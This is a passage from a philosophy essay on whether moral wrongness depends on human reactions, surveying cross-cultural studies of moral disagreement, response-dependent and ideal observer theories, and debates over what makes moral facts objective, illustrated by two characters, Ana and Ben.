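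Later, smaller studies support the same mixed picture. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, studied participants from 45 countries and found that people in every group of cultures were more reluctant to sacrifice someone if it meant using physical force. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, found that English and Chinese participants were both more willing to flip a switch than to push someone, but the Chinese participants were less willing to flip it. They also asked participants how many people out of 100 would find the act acceptable. In both groups, these estimates were higher than participants' ratings of how likely they were to do it themselves, and the gap was larger among the Chinese participants. Jiang and Harvey infer that the Chinese participants paid more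 attention to what other people would think. If so, part of the difference may lie in what people are prepared to say or do, rather than in their first reaction to the case.

There is less evidence about the feelings themselves. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that guilt, shame and anger were more prominent in the stories of groups with more trade and money. But a people can feel guilty without telling many stories about guilt. Bloom similarly complained that the 60-society study did not address the part emotions play in moral judgement. None of this research measured whether people everywhere feel horror at cruelty, as Ben believes they do.

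### Same values, opposite verdicts

People can agree about every value and still disagree about what to do. In another comment on the 60-society study, the philosopher David Wong recalled an old Chinese dispute. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict.

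Suppose Mei and Lin both value family loyalty and respect for property, and agree on how well each choice serves these values. Keeping quiet scores 9 out of 10 for loyalty and 2 for property, while reporting the father scores 1 and 9. Mei weights loyalty at 0.6 and property at 0.4, and Lin does the reverse. Each multiplies the scores by the weights and adds the results.

| | Keep quiet | Report him | Verdict |
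|---|---|---|---|
| Mei | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.2 | Keep quiet |
| Lin | 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.8 | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 9 = 5.8 | Report him |

With these scores, the verdict changes when the weight on loyalty falls below about 0.47. People don't make moral decisions by calculating scores, but the example shows how a modest difference in emphasis can reverse a verdict. An anthropologist who recorded only which values people praise would find no difference between Mei and Lin. Curry and colleagues say that their records did not let them measure how strongly people held each value or how they settled conflicts, but they had the impression that societies ranked the values differently. Some put family before group, while others did the reverse. The duty to take revenge was overwhelming in some places but gave way to group solidarity in others.

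The example also shows why Ana and Ben agree so easily about the dog. Leaving the dog alone does better on every value they care about, so they would reach the same verdict whatever weights they gave those values. "Gratuitous" cruelty is cruelty that serves no purpose worth the suffering, so once people agree that an act is gratuitously cruel, they have little left to disagree about. People can still disagree about whether bullfighting is gratuitous.

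Surveys find agreement about some rankings but not others. An older study, listed in a supplement to Curry and colleagues' paper, found broad agreement across six countries, including India, Iran and the United States, on how to rank offences by seriousness. But people disagree about whether nature or human beings matter more. *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* (2025) draws on surveys of more than 640,000 people, in which at least 25% valued nature over humans and about 35% valued humans over nature. National characteristics explained only 5–7% of the variation, which suggests that the disagreement is not mainly between cultures.

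### Mackie's argument from disagreement

Mackie thought that moral disagreement was evidence against objective values. His "argument from relativity" starts from the fact that moral codes differ between societies, between periods and between groups within a society. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* gives a recent, undramatic example of such differences in people's views about how to behave in places such as offices and parks.

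Mackie's argument against objective values rests on how best to explain moral disagreement, not just on the fact that people disagree. Scientists disagree too, usually because they draw conclusions from inadequate evidence, but he thought moral disagreement had a different source. People seem to approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, rather than live monogamously because they first saw that it was right. If this is typical, differences in how people live explain differences in moral codes better than the idea that everyone is trying to perceive the same objective values and most do it badly. One could therefore accept that people disagree about morality without accepting Mackie's explanation.

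Objectivists reply that many moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts. Villagers who execute a woman because they believe her witchcraft poisoned their children may share their critics' view of murder but be wrong about witchcraft. Objectivists attribute other disagreements to different circumstances. A people who would starve without their winter stores might have good reason to punish theft more harshly than a rich city does, even if both start from the same concern for human life.

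Self-interest can also bias people's judgement. In their comment on the 60-society study, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. The player who did more thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. At least one of them was probably judging by what they stood to gain, and an objectivist can say that such disagreement is no evidence against an objective answer.

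Mackie anticipated the reply that the same general principles can support different rules in different conditions. He accepted this, but said that it would make only the general principles objective. The particular rules would be right only because conditions happened to be as they were. He also doubted that people usually reach moral judgements by applying general principles. More often, he thought, something about an act arouses an immediate response in them, and other people respond differently to the same thing.

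The cross-cultural evidence partly supports both sides. Some rules are widely praised, as we would expect if people start from shared principles and apply them in different conditions. But Mei and Lin disagree even though they accept the same facts, face the same circumstances and have nothing to gain. If real people disagree in this way, the usual replies don't explain it. An objectivist could still say that Mei or Lin has given loyalty the wrong weight, or that the two choices are equally good and neither is required. The studies can't show how common such cases are, because none of them eliminated every difference in belief, circumstance and interest.

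### How much agreement the argument may assume

Ana and Ben's friend can reasonably assume that most societies praise some of the same broad rules, and that people in very different places find some acts harder to justify than others. It is also plausible that nearly everyone would condemn hurting an animal for no reason, although these studies did not test this. The friend can't assume that people rank their values the same way, or that all feel Ben's horror.

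This limits the argument to cases like the dog's. Suppose Ana and Ben discuss the stolen sheep. Ana might think the son ought to report his father, whatever anyone feels about it. Ben might find that human reactions are divided and conclude that it isn't true that the son ought to. They would then disagree about a moral verdict, and the argument's second premise would be false. The division would not refute Ana, since the people who disagree with her could be mistaken. Agreement about the dog does not prove her right either, because Ben also expects people to agree about it.

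## How shared reactions could make moral claims true

Even where people agree, their agreement is a fact about psychology. Ben still has to get from "human beings recoil from this" to "this is wrong". People also recoil from spiders and open wounds, so recoil alone can't be enough. Philosophers who try to take this step usually start from a comparison with colour.

A ripe tomato is still red in a dark cellar, and a colour-blind man who thinks it is brown is mistaken. Yet on one long-standing view, to be red is just to be disposed to look red to people with normal sight in daylight. *Response-Dependence* (Yates, 2008) describes such properties as dispositions that involve human beings. To have one is to have some other property that causes us to respond in a characteristic way. The tomato's other property is the way its skin reflects light. In the case of the dog, the other property is that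 the teenagers are hurting an animal for nothing, and the response is horror. For Ben, the act's wrongness is its power to produce that response.

Such properties are response-dependent, and a response-dependent theory of wrongness has this general form:

*x is wrong if and only if group G would react to x with response R in conditions C.*

The word "would" allows an act to be wrong even if nobody ever finds out about it. But "if and only if" is too weak to express Ben's view, because Ana could also accept the schema if she thought that the people in G, in conditions C, were good at noticing wrongness. Ben has to say that the act is wrong *because* people would react that way. *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False* (Koons 2003) compares this issue to the question in Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because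 they love it.

### The reaction, the group and the conditions

Ben has been taking R to be horror, but stealing a bag is wrong and horrifies hardly anyone. Koons argues that no other emotion fits either. Wrong acts make some people angry and others disgusted or sad, and any of these reactions can be appropriate. Koons describes a Tibetan monk who survived when Chinese soldiers killed almost everyone else in his monastery. The monk spoke of his sadness at the stain on the soldiers' souls, and it would be odd to tell him he should have been angry instead. Saying that an act is wrong if it causes anger *or* disgust *or* sadness doesn't help, because people also get angry at mere incompetence.

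Ben could answer that R is disapproval, which an angry person and a sad one can share. But if disapproving of an act just means judging it to be wrong, he would be explaining wrongness in terms of judgements about wrongness. He needs to explain disapproval as a feeling or attitude that someone could have without already judging the act to be wrong.

Defining the group G raises a different problem. For colour, G leaves out people with defective sight, and an optician can find the defect without first deciding what colour tomatoes are. *Considering Dispositional Moral Realism* (Singh 2022) discusses Simon Blackburn's doubt that anything similar is possible in ethics. If one of the teenagers feels nothing when the dog howls, there is no moral sense organ for a doctor to examine, and it is hard to say what is wrong with the teenager except that he doesn't mind cruelty. But Ben can't define normal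 human beings as those who recoil from cruelty, because it would then be true by definition that normal human beings recoil from it.

The conditions C correspond to daylight. In the version Singh defends, the people reacting must be impartial, disinterested and consistent, and must know all the *non-moral* facts. If they had to know that cruelty was wrong before they reacted, its wrongness could not depend on their reactions.

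In *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint*, Millgram objects that anyone can change a thing's colour by painting it. If wrongness were like colour, we should be able to change it too, by putting something between the act and the people who react to it. Ben can rule out the obvious ways of doing this by requiring that those people be fully informed. A pleasant official name for torture, for example, prevents horror only while people don't know what it refers to. Still, painting a red door green really does change its colour, while renaming torture leaves it as bad as ever, so wrongness is only partly like colour.

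### Correcting people's reactions

Suppose a town forbids low-caste families to use the common well. A woman from one of these families draws water there, and her neighbours beat her for it. Of the town's hundred adults, ninety are disgusted that she touched the well and only ten are troubled by the beating. If right and wrong depended on how most townspeople actually react, the woman would have acted wrongly and her neighbours would not have.

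Ben can reply that the reactions that count are those of all humanity, not just the town, and that most people elsewhere would be appalled by the beating. But this reply depends on what most people happen to feel, and most of humanity could share a prejudice. Most theorists who base morality on human reactions therefore correct those reactions in some way.

David Hume discussed a milder form of bias in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that people feel more strongly about those close to them than about distant strangers, but do not think that distance makes anyone less virtuous. A man may feel warmer towards his hard-working servant than towards Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history books, without thinking the servant more admirable. Hume thought that people correct for their own position, much as they allow for distance when they judge the size of an object. They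 consider how someone's character affects the people who deal with him, and approve or disapprove from this common point of view. Ben could also use this idea to answer the evidence that people condemn distant wrongs less severely, by saying that such people have not corrected for distance.

Hume's friend Adam Smith described the correction as the work of an imagined judge, the impartial spectator. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* reconstructs Smith's account in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) as follows. We imagine ourselves in another person's situation and approve of their feelings if they match the ones we then have. Others judge us in the same way, and we learn to see ourselves through their eyes. But we find that they are often ignorant of the facts or have something to gain. Since we want to deserve approval, not merely receive it, we begin to imagine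 the judgment of someone who knows the facts and has, in Smith's words, "no particular connexion" with anyone involved.

In the town with the well, such a spectator might be impartial only among the people the town thinks worth considering, just as slaveholders could be scrupulously fair to one another. Ben-Moshe therefore distinguishes a societal spectator, who applies a society's standards fairly, from a universal spectator, who considers everyone affected by an act and can condemn the standards themselves. Although no custom could make slavery acceptable, the universal spectator still leaves room for local customs. Smith observed that a degree of thrift that would look miserly in a Polish nobleman would seem extravagant in a citizen of Amsterdam, and he thought that a nation's manners generally suited its situation.

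Ben-Moshe also suggests how a slaveholder might come to take the wider view. The slaveholder learns more about the people he has enslaved and imagines himself in their place. He then starts to give their interests some weight, which makes it easier to imagine what their lives are like *for them*. Finally, he sees their interests as equal to his own. Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In 1788 Newton wrote that people who defended the trade were misinformed about Africans, and he urged readers to imagine the captives' terror. Ben-Moshe recognises that the case gives his account only limited support, because Newton had also converted to Christianity.

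In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed a far more demanding standard. His ideal observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine all of them at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise normal. Firth admitted that this was "a partial description of God". On his theory, an act is wrong if any such observer would react to it in a certain way. Such an observer would have no prejudices that depend on ignorance, but Ben-Moshe objects that it is unclear how we could know how it would react.

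In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, David Lewis (1999) proposed that something is a value just in case we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. By "valuing" something he meant desiring to desire it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value them. As Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Lewis's ideal conditions require only a completely accurate power of imagination, not complete knowledge. On this theory, facts about value are facts about human psychology, but people can still be wrong about them because they may have failed to imagine what something would be like.

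Lewis's theory is about value in general, but Ben needs a theory of right and wrong. Michael Smith (1989), who has defended a similar approach, thought that a theory of right and wrong should be derived partly from a theory of value.

Any of these corrections would probably change the verdict about the well. Suppose the ninety people were disgusted because they believed the woman's touch polluted the water. They learn that it doesn't, imagine the beating from her point of view, and set aside any advantage they get from the rule. Now nobody minds her drawing water, and ninety-five of the hundred recoil from the beating. The other five know the same facts and have nothing to gain, but they would still rather see someone beaten than see a person of low rank defy the rule.

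Ben has to decide whether these five matter. If everyone in the group must share the reaction, it isn't true that the neighbours acted wrongly. If a majority is enough, he has to explain why right and wrong should depend on a majority, even an ideally informed one.

### Reactions that an act merits

John McDowell and David Wiggins avoid this problem because they do not count reactions. *Are Moral Qualities Response-dependent?* (Cuneo 2001) summarises McDowell's proposal as the view that moral qualities are dispositions to produce *merited* responses in appropriate people.

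McDowell (2006), in *Response to Dan López de Sa*, says he thinks values differ from colours in this respect. A tomato is red if it looks red to the right people in the right light, and it makes no sense to ask whether it deserves to look red. But people who are horrified by the beating have a reason to be, and on McDowell's view they are responding to that reason. Jaffro, in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, similarly contrasts seeing a colour with judging what is morally desirable, which a responsible person does in light of many considerations.

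On this version, the approval of the five people doesn't affect whether the beating is wrong. The beating merits horror, and they are failing to respond as they should. Koons notes that slavery could likewise have merited outrage even when most people were incapable of feeling it.

| Version | Did the woman act wrongly? | Did her neighbours act wrongly? |
|---|---|---|
| What most of the town actually feels | Yes | No |
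| What all would feel after correction | No | No |
| What most would feel after correction | No | Yes |
| What the acts merit | No | Yes |

Appealing to merited reactions leads to the verdict that Ana and Ben both want, but it is unclear how much this explains. If "the beating merits horror" means that the beating is wrong, the theory amounts to the claim that an act is wrong if and only if it is wrong, which Ana could accept without giving up any of her view.

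Wiggins accepted that his account was circular, but in *A Sensible Subjectivism?* (1987) he denied that this made it empty. For comparison, a joke is funny if it merits amusement, and it is hard to say what amusement is without mentioning things that people find funny. We still learn something from seeing how the two ideas fit together, for example that a creature incapable of amusement would not fully understand what it is for a joke to be funny. Wiggins and McDowell think that moral ideas and moral feelings are connected in a similar way, and they are not trying to define wrongness in non-moral terms.

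Ben wants more than this, because he thinks the horror helps to *make* cruelty wrong. If he says cruelty is wrong because it merits horror, Ana will ask why it merits horror. If he answers that an animal is suffering for nothing, he has given Ana's own explanation of why cruelty is wrong. He can't go back to actual reactions either, because then the woman's neighbours would be right wherever their prejudice was common enough. He therefore has good reason to choose idealised reactions, the ones people would have if they were informed, impartial or otherwise improved.

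### Does Ben have a reason to idealise?

Enoch argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that people with views like Ben's are not entitled to do this. He compared idealised reactions to a watch with a fresh battery. We replace the battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and we want it to show the right time. If the reading on the watch *made* it that time, the watch could never be wrong, and we would have no such reason to replace the battery.

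Ana can likewise say that she trusts informed and impartial people because they are more likely to notice what is wrong. Ben can't say this, because he thinks the reactions make the act wrong. He might say that he idealises because actual reactions give the wrong answer about the woman at the well. But then he seems to be adjusting his theory to fit answers he already accepts on other grounds, which Enoch considers ad hoc.

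Sobel replied on behalf of people who think that what is good for a person depends on that person's desires. Imagine a careful test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her rinse her mouth between samples, vary the order, and make sure the first flavour doesn't taste of toothpaste. These precautions help ensure that she is reacting to the ice cream as it really tastes, and they make sense even though there is no flavour she *ought* to like best. In general, Sobel argues, a desire based on a false idea of something is not really a desire for that thing as it is. So someone who thinks that a person's good depends on her desires has a reason to consult the desires she would have if she knew what her options were like.

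Enoch also claimed that such theorists should start from people's actual desires, since they want a person's good to suit her as she is. Sobel doesn't think idealised desires are any worse in this respect. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream but would love it need not feel that a friend who recommends it is forcing it on her.

Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, again observing that philosophers who base normative facts on our responses usually count only some of the responses we actually have. He had earlier put the same challenge to philosophers who count only some actual desires, such as those that people identify with. Dorsey thinks both sides have overlooked how many roles idealisation can play. He agrees with Sobel that anyone who bases a person's good on her attitudes should idealise them, but not in the way most such philosophers do.

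Even if Sobel is right about ice cream, his reply explains only why Ben should consult people who know what happened at the well, since people who are disgusted because they think the water is polluted are not reacting to what the woman did. It does not explain why the people Ben consults should also be impartial. A person can know exactly what a beating is like for the victim and enjoy watching it, just as the ice cream taster can know exactly how each flavour tastes without caring what anyone else likes.

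Ben-Moshe offers a separate reason for impartiality, based on how people already justify their moral judgements. We discount judges who are ignorant or have something to gain, and even slaveholders expect impartiality when they settle disputes among themselves. We can therefore defend the impartial spectator by appealing to standards people already accept. Ben-Moshe adds that since our first moral assessments are patterns of approval and disapproval, we may treat an impartial spectator's approval as what makes an act right, not just as evidence that it is right.

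Ana would dispute this last step. She can say that approval was always an attempt to detect what is right, and that we distrust biased judges because they are unreliable, like a watch with a weak battery. Enoch likewise thinks that everyday moral practice presupposes values independent of our responses. Ben-Moshe does not claim to have ruled this view out, and writes partly for people already drawn to basing morality on human responses. So the practice of correcting for bias does not show whether Ana or Ben is right about what makes cruelty wrong.

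Jurjako, in *Normative Reasons*, suggests two other replies. One is that people already idealise when they talk about colour. We say that a dress has the colour it appears to have in daylight, not under a street lamp, without supposing that colours are independent of how things look. This shows that idealising can be compatible with response-dependence, though Ben would still have to explain why impartiality is the moral counterpart of daylight. The other reply is to propose revising how people think about reasons, instead of claiming to describe it. Enoch concedes that his objection is much weaker against such a proposal. But Ben would then find it harder to claim that his theory is about wrongness in the ordinary sense.

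### Would idealised people agree?

Even if Ben can justify idealising, he still needs the idealised reactions to be shared. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that they would be. He held that when we say people have a reason to do something, we imply that everyone who was fully rational would want it done in those circumstances. Fully rational people would have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and would have made their desires coherent. Smith thought that if such people would not converge on the same desires, there would be no moral facts. But he expected them to converge, because moral argument has produced agreement before, for instance about slavery. He thought many remaining disagreements persist because people have deferred to some authority instead of thinking freely.

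Past agreement is only weak evidence that people's reactions would converge. People who changed their minds about slavery may have had much in common with those who persuaded them, and political pressure or imitation can spread an opinion just as good arguments can. Koons thinks that the expectation of convergence depends on too simple a picture of psychological dispositions. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls non-convergence a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's.

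Mei and Lin's disagreement about whether a son should report his father for stealing a sheep shows how the problem could arise. They differed only in how much weight they gave to family loyalty, and more information or greater impartiality would not obviously change that. Smith could add that their values must be coherent. But Mei's weighting might fit her belief that close relationships matter more than anything else, while Lin's might fit her belief that a community depends on applying its rules to everyone. Both sets of values could then be coherent, and Mei and Lin would still disagree about the son.

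Ben could require the idealised people to give loyalty the correct weight, but then he would need a correct weight that didn't depend on their reactions. He could instead say there is one truth for Mei and another for Lin, but then he would no longer be claiming that the same moral truths hold for everyone.

Ben has a better option in the view of Thomas Carson, whom Ben-Moshe cites. Carson held that if ideal observers would agree about some moral questions but not others, only the questions they agree about have objectively correct answers. On this view, Ben can say that tormenting the dog is wrong for everyone, and that it is neither true nor false that the son ought to report his father. This would also fit the mix of agreement and disagreement in the trolley studies. But those studies recorded actual reactions, and no one can survey fully informed and impartial people to find out where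 they would agree.

McDowell can allow that either Mei or Lin is right, even if they never settle their disagreement. He points out that a person can be right about something without being able to persuade everyone, and that someone may fail to see the force of a good argument through no fault of their own.

Ben can't say this, because for him the agreement is what makes a moral claim true. He can accept having no answer about the sheep, but the five people who still approve of the beating are a more serious problem. If he excludes them from the group because they aren't horrified, he makes his theory trivial. If he includes them and requires everyone to agree, his theory implies that the beating wasn't wrong. His best hope is that nobody who was really informed and impartial would react as they do, but this is a prediction about human psychology and could be false.

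## Whether facts that depend on human reactions can be objective

Suppose Ben's prediction is true, and everyone who was informed and impartial would recoil from cruelty. Ana could accept this and still ask the first of the four questions, which is whether cruelty is wrong partly *because* people would recoil from it. She might object that Ben makes wrongness depend on our minds, so it isn't objective. Both parts of this objection are harder to defend than they look, because almost everyone's moral theory makes wrongness depend on minds somehow, and Rosen argued that a fact can depend on minds and still be as objective as any other.

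### Ways of depending on minds

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce goes through some well-known theories and finds it hard to think of any serious one on which moral truths exist but have nothing to do with minds. Utilitarians think people ought to produce as much happiness as possible, and happiness is a state of mind. Immanuel Kant thought our duties depend on which principles we can consistently will everyone to follow, and willing is something minds do. John Rawls explained fairness by what self-interested people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Even Richard Boyd, author of *How to Be a Moral Realist*, identified goodness with a cluster of properties that help to satisfy human needs, and a creature without a mind would have few of those needs.

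Ana's view belongs on the list too, since she thinks cruelty is wrong because of the suffering it causes. So the term "mind-independent" is too coarse to separate her view from Ben's. Joyce says that anyone who uses the term has to explain what counts as "mind" and what counts as depending on it. "Mind" could mean only thoughts and feelings, or it could include languages, customs and institutions. Dependence can also mean different things. A car wouldn't exist if people hadn't designed and built it, but once built, it doesn't need anyone to think about it. Roderick Firth called his ideal observer theory objectivist because it doesn't require an ideal observer to exist, only that such an observer *would* react in a certain way. By that standard, Ben became an objectivist when he turned to idealised reactions.

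A stricter definition of realism seems to misclassify some theories of the mind. Michael Devitt, whom Dunaway quotes, requires real things to have their nature "whatever we believe, think, or can discover". Dunaway considers the general version of this idea, that realism about a subject is the view that its facts do not depend on mental facts. Since nothing depends on itself, every theory of the mind would then count as realist, including behaviourism. But behaviourism holds that being in pain is just being disposed to scream, grimace and so on, which looks like a denial of realism about pain.

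### Rosen's argument

Rosen's 1994 argument uses an example from constitutional law. Suppose that a law is constitutional if and only if the US Supreme Court would judge it to be so after looking into the matter. Constitutionality then depends on the reactions of nine people. But how they would react is a fact about them, which Rosen thought no less objective than a fact about how "any other collection of animals" would respond to a stimulus. If the law's being constitutional just *is* this fact, it is hard to see how it could be any less objective.

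The same reasoning applies to Ben's theory. Whether informed and impartial people would recoil from tormenting a dog is a question of psychology, and everyone alive could get the answer wrong. If the act's wrongness just is its power to make such people recoil, then its wrongness is as objective as a mouse's tendency to run from a cat. Ana could then no longer say that only her moral facts are objective.

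Dunaway sets out the argument in symbols. Let O(p) mean that it is objective that p, and let RD(p) mean that p is response-dependent.

1. O(RD(p))
2. O(RD(p)) → O(p)
3. Therefore, O(p)

The second step goes from "it is objective that p is response-dependent" to "it is objective that p". If a similar step were valid for every proposed mark of non-objectivity, everything would be objective, and the word would no longer mark a distinction. Dunaway calls the general form of this step Collapse.

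The step is more plausible on one reading of RD(p) than on another. RD(p) could mean that whether a law is constitutional *depends on* how the court would rule. This dependence could be objective even if the law's constitutionality were not. Similarly, it may be objectively true that a diamond's price depends on what buyers think it is worth, but Joyce still uses the price as an example of a non-objective fact. RD(p) could also mean that the court *would uphold* this particular law. Rosen's remarks about the court fit this second reading. They support his conclusion if being constitutional and being something the court would uphold are the same fact. If these are different facts, Rosen also needs the principle that when we can mechanically read off one set of facts from another set that is clearly objective, the first set must be objective too.

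Dunaway considers Collapse very dubious if objectivity concerns what people can know. On one such account, a subject is non-objective if anyone who forms a competent belief about it is guaranteed to know. If I competently judge that a joke is funny, I know that it is. But I could competently judge whether there is a chair in the next room and still not know, because someone has misled me.

Now imagine a situation in which competent thinkers can know only the non-objective facts, so that being objective amounts to being unknowable. Let K(p) mean that they can know that p. Since being knowable is now the mark of non-objectivity, Collapse becomes:

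O(K(p)) → O(p)

Replacing "objective" with "not knowable" gives:

¬K(K(p)) → ¬K(p)

This is equivalent to K(p) → K(K(p)), which says that if these people can know something, they can also know that they know it. Dunaway rejects this principle, because a person might know that she is cold without knowing that she knows it. So Collapse fails on this account of objectivity.

But this doesn't help Ana, because Dunaway later reaches a similar conclusion about ethics from a narrower premise. The premise is that if facts about minds are objective, so is whatever depends on them. Suppose that Ana ought to give her friend an ice cream if the friend wants one. The friend convincingly pretends to want one, so Ana concludes that she ought to give her one. Ana has reasoned competently and is still wrong. The moral fact is therefore objective by the standard just described, even though it depends on what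 her friend wants. Ben's moral facts would be objective too, because a competent person could be wrong about what informed and impartial people would feel.

### Discovery and dependence

Joyce replies to Rosen in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Subjectivism and the anthropological perspective*. He accepts that outsiders can always make discoveries about things that depend on other people's minds. Someone might discover that the pavlova was invented in Australia and not New Zealand, but the pavlova would still be an invention.

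His main example comes from George Berkeley, who thought that only minds and their ideas exist. For Berkeley, when Fred sees a table, the table is an idea in Fred's mind, and "there is a table" is true because Fred has that idea. Suppose an angel studies Fred's mind and discovers that he is seeing a table. The angel did nothing to bring this about, so it has made a real discovery. But if that were enough to make the table objective, tables would be objective even in a world where they are only ideas. So a thing can be discovered without being independent of minds.

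One could say instead that the table is subjective for Fred and objective for the angel. Joyce thinks this is coherent but unattractive, because philosophers have traditionally held that whether a fact depends on minds does not vary with who is considering it.

Rosen could answer that his argument was about more than discovery. If the table is only Fred's idea, it is as real as that idea, and the angel example doesn't show otherwise. But Joyce's reply still helps Ana, because it separates two claims she had treated as one. Facts about Fred's table may depend on his mind, unlike facts about Jupiter's chemistry, and still be just as real. Ana can therefore let Ben call his moral facts "objective" and still deny that human horror helps to make cruelty wrong.

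### Four definitions, tried on Ana and Ben

If Ana wants to reserve the word "objective" for her own view, she needs a definition under which objective wrongness can depend on a dog's suffering but not on people's horror at it.

Elizabeth Tropman proposed a definition in 2018, which Joyce discusses. On her definition, a moral fact about an act is objective unless it depends *only* on two kinds of thing: what someone thinks or feels about the act's having that moral quality, and someone's feelings towards the act itself. These people may be hypothetical, so Ben can't make his view objective by appealing to idealised reactions. Joyce points out that utilitarianism counts as objective on this definition, because whether an act is obligatory depends on how it compares with the alternatives as well as on how happy it makes people. Ana's view counts as objective too. But because of the word "only",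 Ben's view may also count if he says that the suffering and the horror *together* make the act wrong. Without that word the definition would exclude Ben's view, but it might also exclude some utilitarian views. When a crowd enjoys a concert, their enjoyment is a feeling towards the concert, and for a utilitarian that enjoyment is part of what makes holding the concert right.

Crispin Wright generalised the *Euthyphro* question of which comes first, piety or the gods' love of it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains. If the best judgements about something always match the facts, the judgements may be *tracking* facts that are already settled, or they may be *determining* what the facts are. Wright's test for telling these apart begins with a formula:

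*If conditions C hold, then x is F if and only if S judges that x is F.*

The conditions come first because creating them can change the thing being judged. For example, a red chameleon sitting on a green carpet in the dark might turn green if someone switched on the light. A theory on which things are red only if they would look red in good light would then wrongly imply that the chameleon isn't red in the dark.

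For judgements to determine the facts, the formula has to meet four requirements. Anyone who has the concept F must be able to see that the formula is true just by reflecting. The conditions C must not amount to "whatever it takes to get the answer right", and they must not take for granted which things are F. There must also be no better explanation of why the formula meets these three requirements than that judgements determine the facts. Wright thinks colour meets all four but shape does not, because measuring a thing's sides and angles overrides how it looks, and we know only from experience that careful observers' judgements will agree with the measurements.

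Wright's moral example is the judgement that Jones's remark was culpably insensitive. A good judge would need to know Jones's motives and the consequences he could foresee, but would also need to accept the right moral principles or have the right moral feelings. Describing the judge this way takes moral facts for granted and makes it hard to see how the judge could go wrong, so the formula fails two of the requirements. Wright concludes that moral qualities are not like colours in this respect, though he doesn't think they are like shapes either.

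Ben could replace the judgement with horror and require only that the people be informed, impartial and consistent. This would avoid assuming any moral facts, but he would have trouble meeting the first requirement. Ana understands the word "wrong" as well as he does, and she doesn't learn by reflection that such people would recoil from all and only wrong acts. If the five townspeople who still approve of the beating are possible, she has a reason to doubt it. Ben might reply that his theory is a discovery, like the finding that water is H2O, which nobody could have made by thinking about the word "water", but he would then be rejecting Wright's test.

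The contrast behind the test is close to what Ana and Ben disagree about, though the test doesn't settle who is right. Ana only has to deny that people's recoiling from cruelty helps make it wrong. She doesn't have to say that they recoil because it is wrong, since she could think that the dog's suffering both makes the act wrong and causes people to recoil.

Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, asks whether someone like Ana should care about this. He compares the realist's idea of moral judgement to taking a photograph. If two photographs of the same scene conflict, a camera must be faulty or someone must have misused it. A realist therefore has to say that whenever two people disagree about, for instance, suicide or the moral status of animals, at least one of them has reasoned badly, lacked information or been unfit to judge. Wright doubts this. He suggests that a moral claim could be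 true if people can justify it by moral standards and it stays justified however much more they learn and reflect. He thinks people drawn to realism really want moral thinking to converge. If it doesn't, he sees little consolation in independent moral facts that our own culture might be unable to discover.

Ana can reply that she wanted to know what makes cruelty wrong, not to be consoled. The photograph standard also may not distinguish her view from Ben's. Two people who disagree about what someone wants can't both be right, and Dunaway argues that at least one of them must have reasoned badly or had inadequate evidence. By the same reasoning, a disagreement about mind-dependent moral facts would involve a mistake, either about people's minds or about how morality depends on them. The second kind of mistake is less clearly like a faulty camera, because Ana and Ben disagree about how morality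 depends on minds and neither seems to have overlooked anything.

Dunaway proposes that a view is realist about a subject if it makes that subject more fundamental than the main competing views do. Behaviourists have to define pain by a long list of different kinds of behaviour, whereas those who identify pain with a brain state can define it more simply, and so make it more fundamental. The acts that Ben's view counts as wrong may similarly have little in common except their effect on human beings. If Ana thought that all wrong acts cause needless suffering, wrongness would be simpler on her view. But if she thinks that theft and broken promises are wrong for separate reasons, she may need a long list too. Whether a view counts as realist also depends on which views it is compared with. Ben looks like a realist beside Hobbes, who tied value to each speaker's desires, but less like one beside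 Ana. This would explain why philosophers disagree about what to call him, but it wouldn't give Ana the sharp line she wants.

The most recent proposal, in *Grounding objectivity* (Thompson 2025), is about what *grounds* a thought, meaning what would make it true. A thought is subjective if its grounds include the thinker's own attitude towards something essential to the thought, and otherwise it is objective. "Marmite is delicious" is subjective if what makes it true is how Marmite tastes to the person thinking it. "Children have minds" is objective, even though it is about minds, because the thinker's attitude to children doesn't help to make it true. Thompson first considered a version that mentioned the thinker instead of the thinker's attitude, but under that version "I have hands" would be subjective.

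Ana's thought that cruelty is wrong is objective by this standard. Whether Ben's is objective depends on which reactions he appeals to. If people's actual reactions make cruelty wrong, Ben's own horror is a very small part of what makes his thought true, so the thought is subjective. If the reactions are those of idealised people, his actual horror plays no part and the thought is objective. Oddly, if actual reactions are what count, Joyce's angel, which isn't human, could have the same thought as Ben, and it would be objective for the angel and subjective for Ben. However, Thompson was distinguishing subjective thoughts from objective ones, not trying to classify theories like Ben's.

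An obvious change is to count anyone's attitudes, including hypothetical ones, instead of only the thinker's. Ben's thought would then fail the test in both versions. But so would the thought that most people like sugar, which is an ordinary truth of psychology. Rosen would be right to say that such truths are not second-rate. The amended definition does separate Ana from Ben, as long as nobody takes "not objective" to mean "less real".

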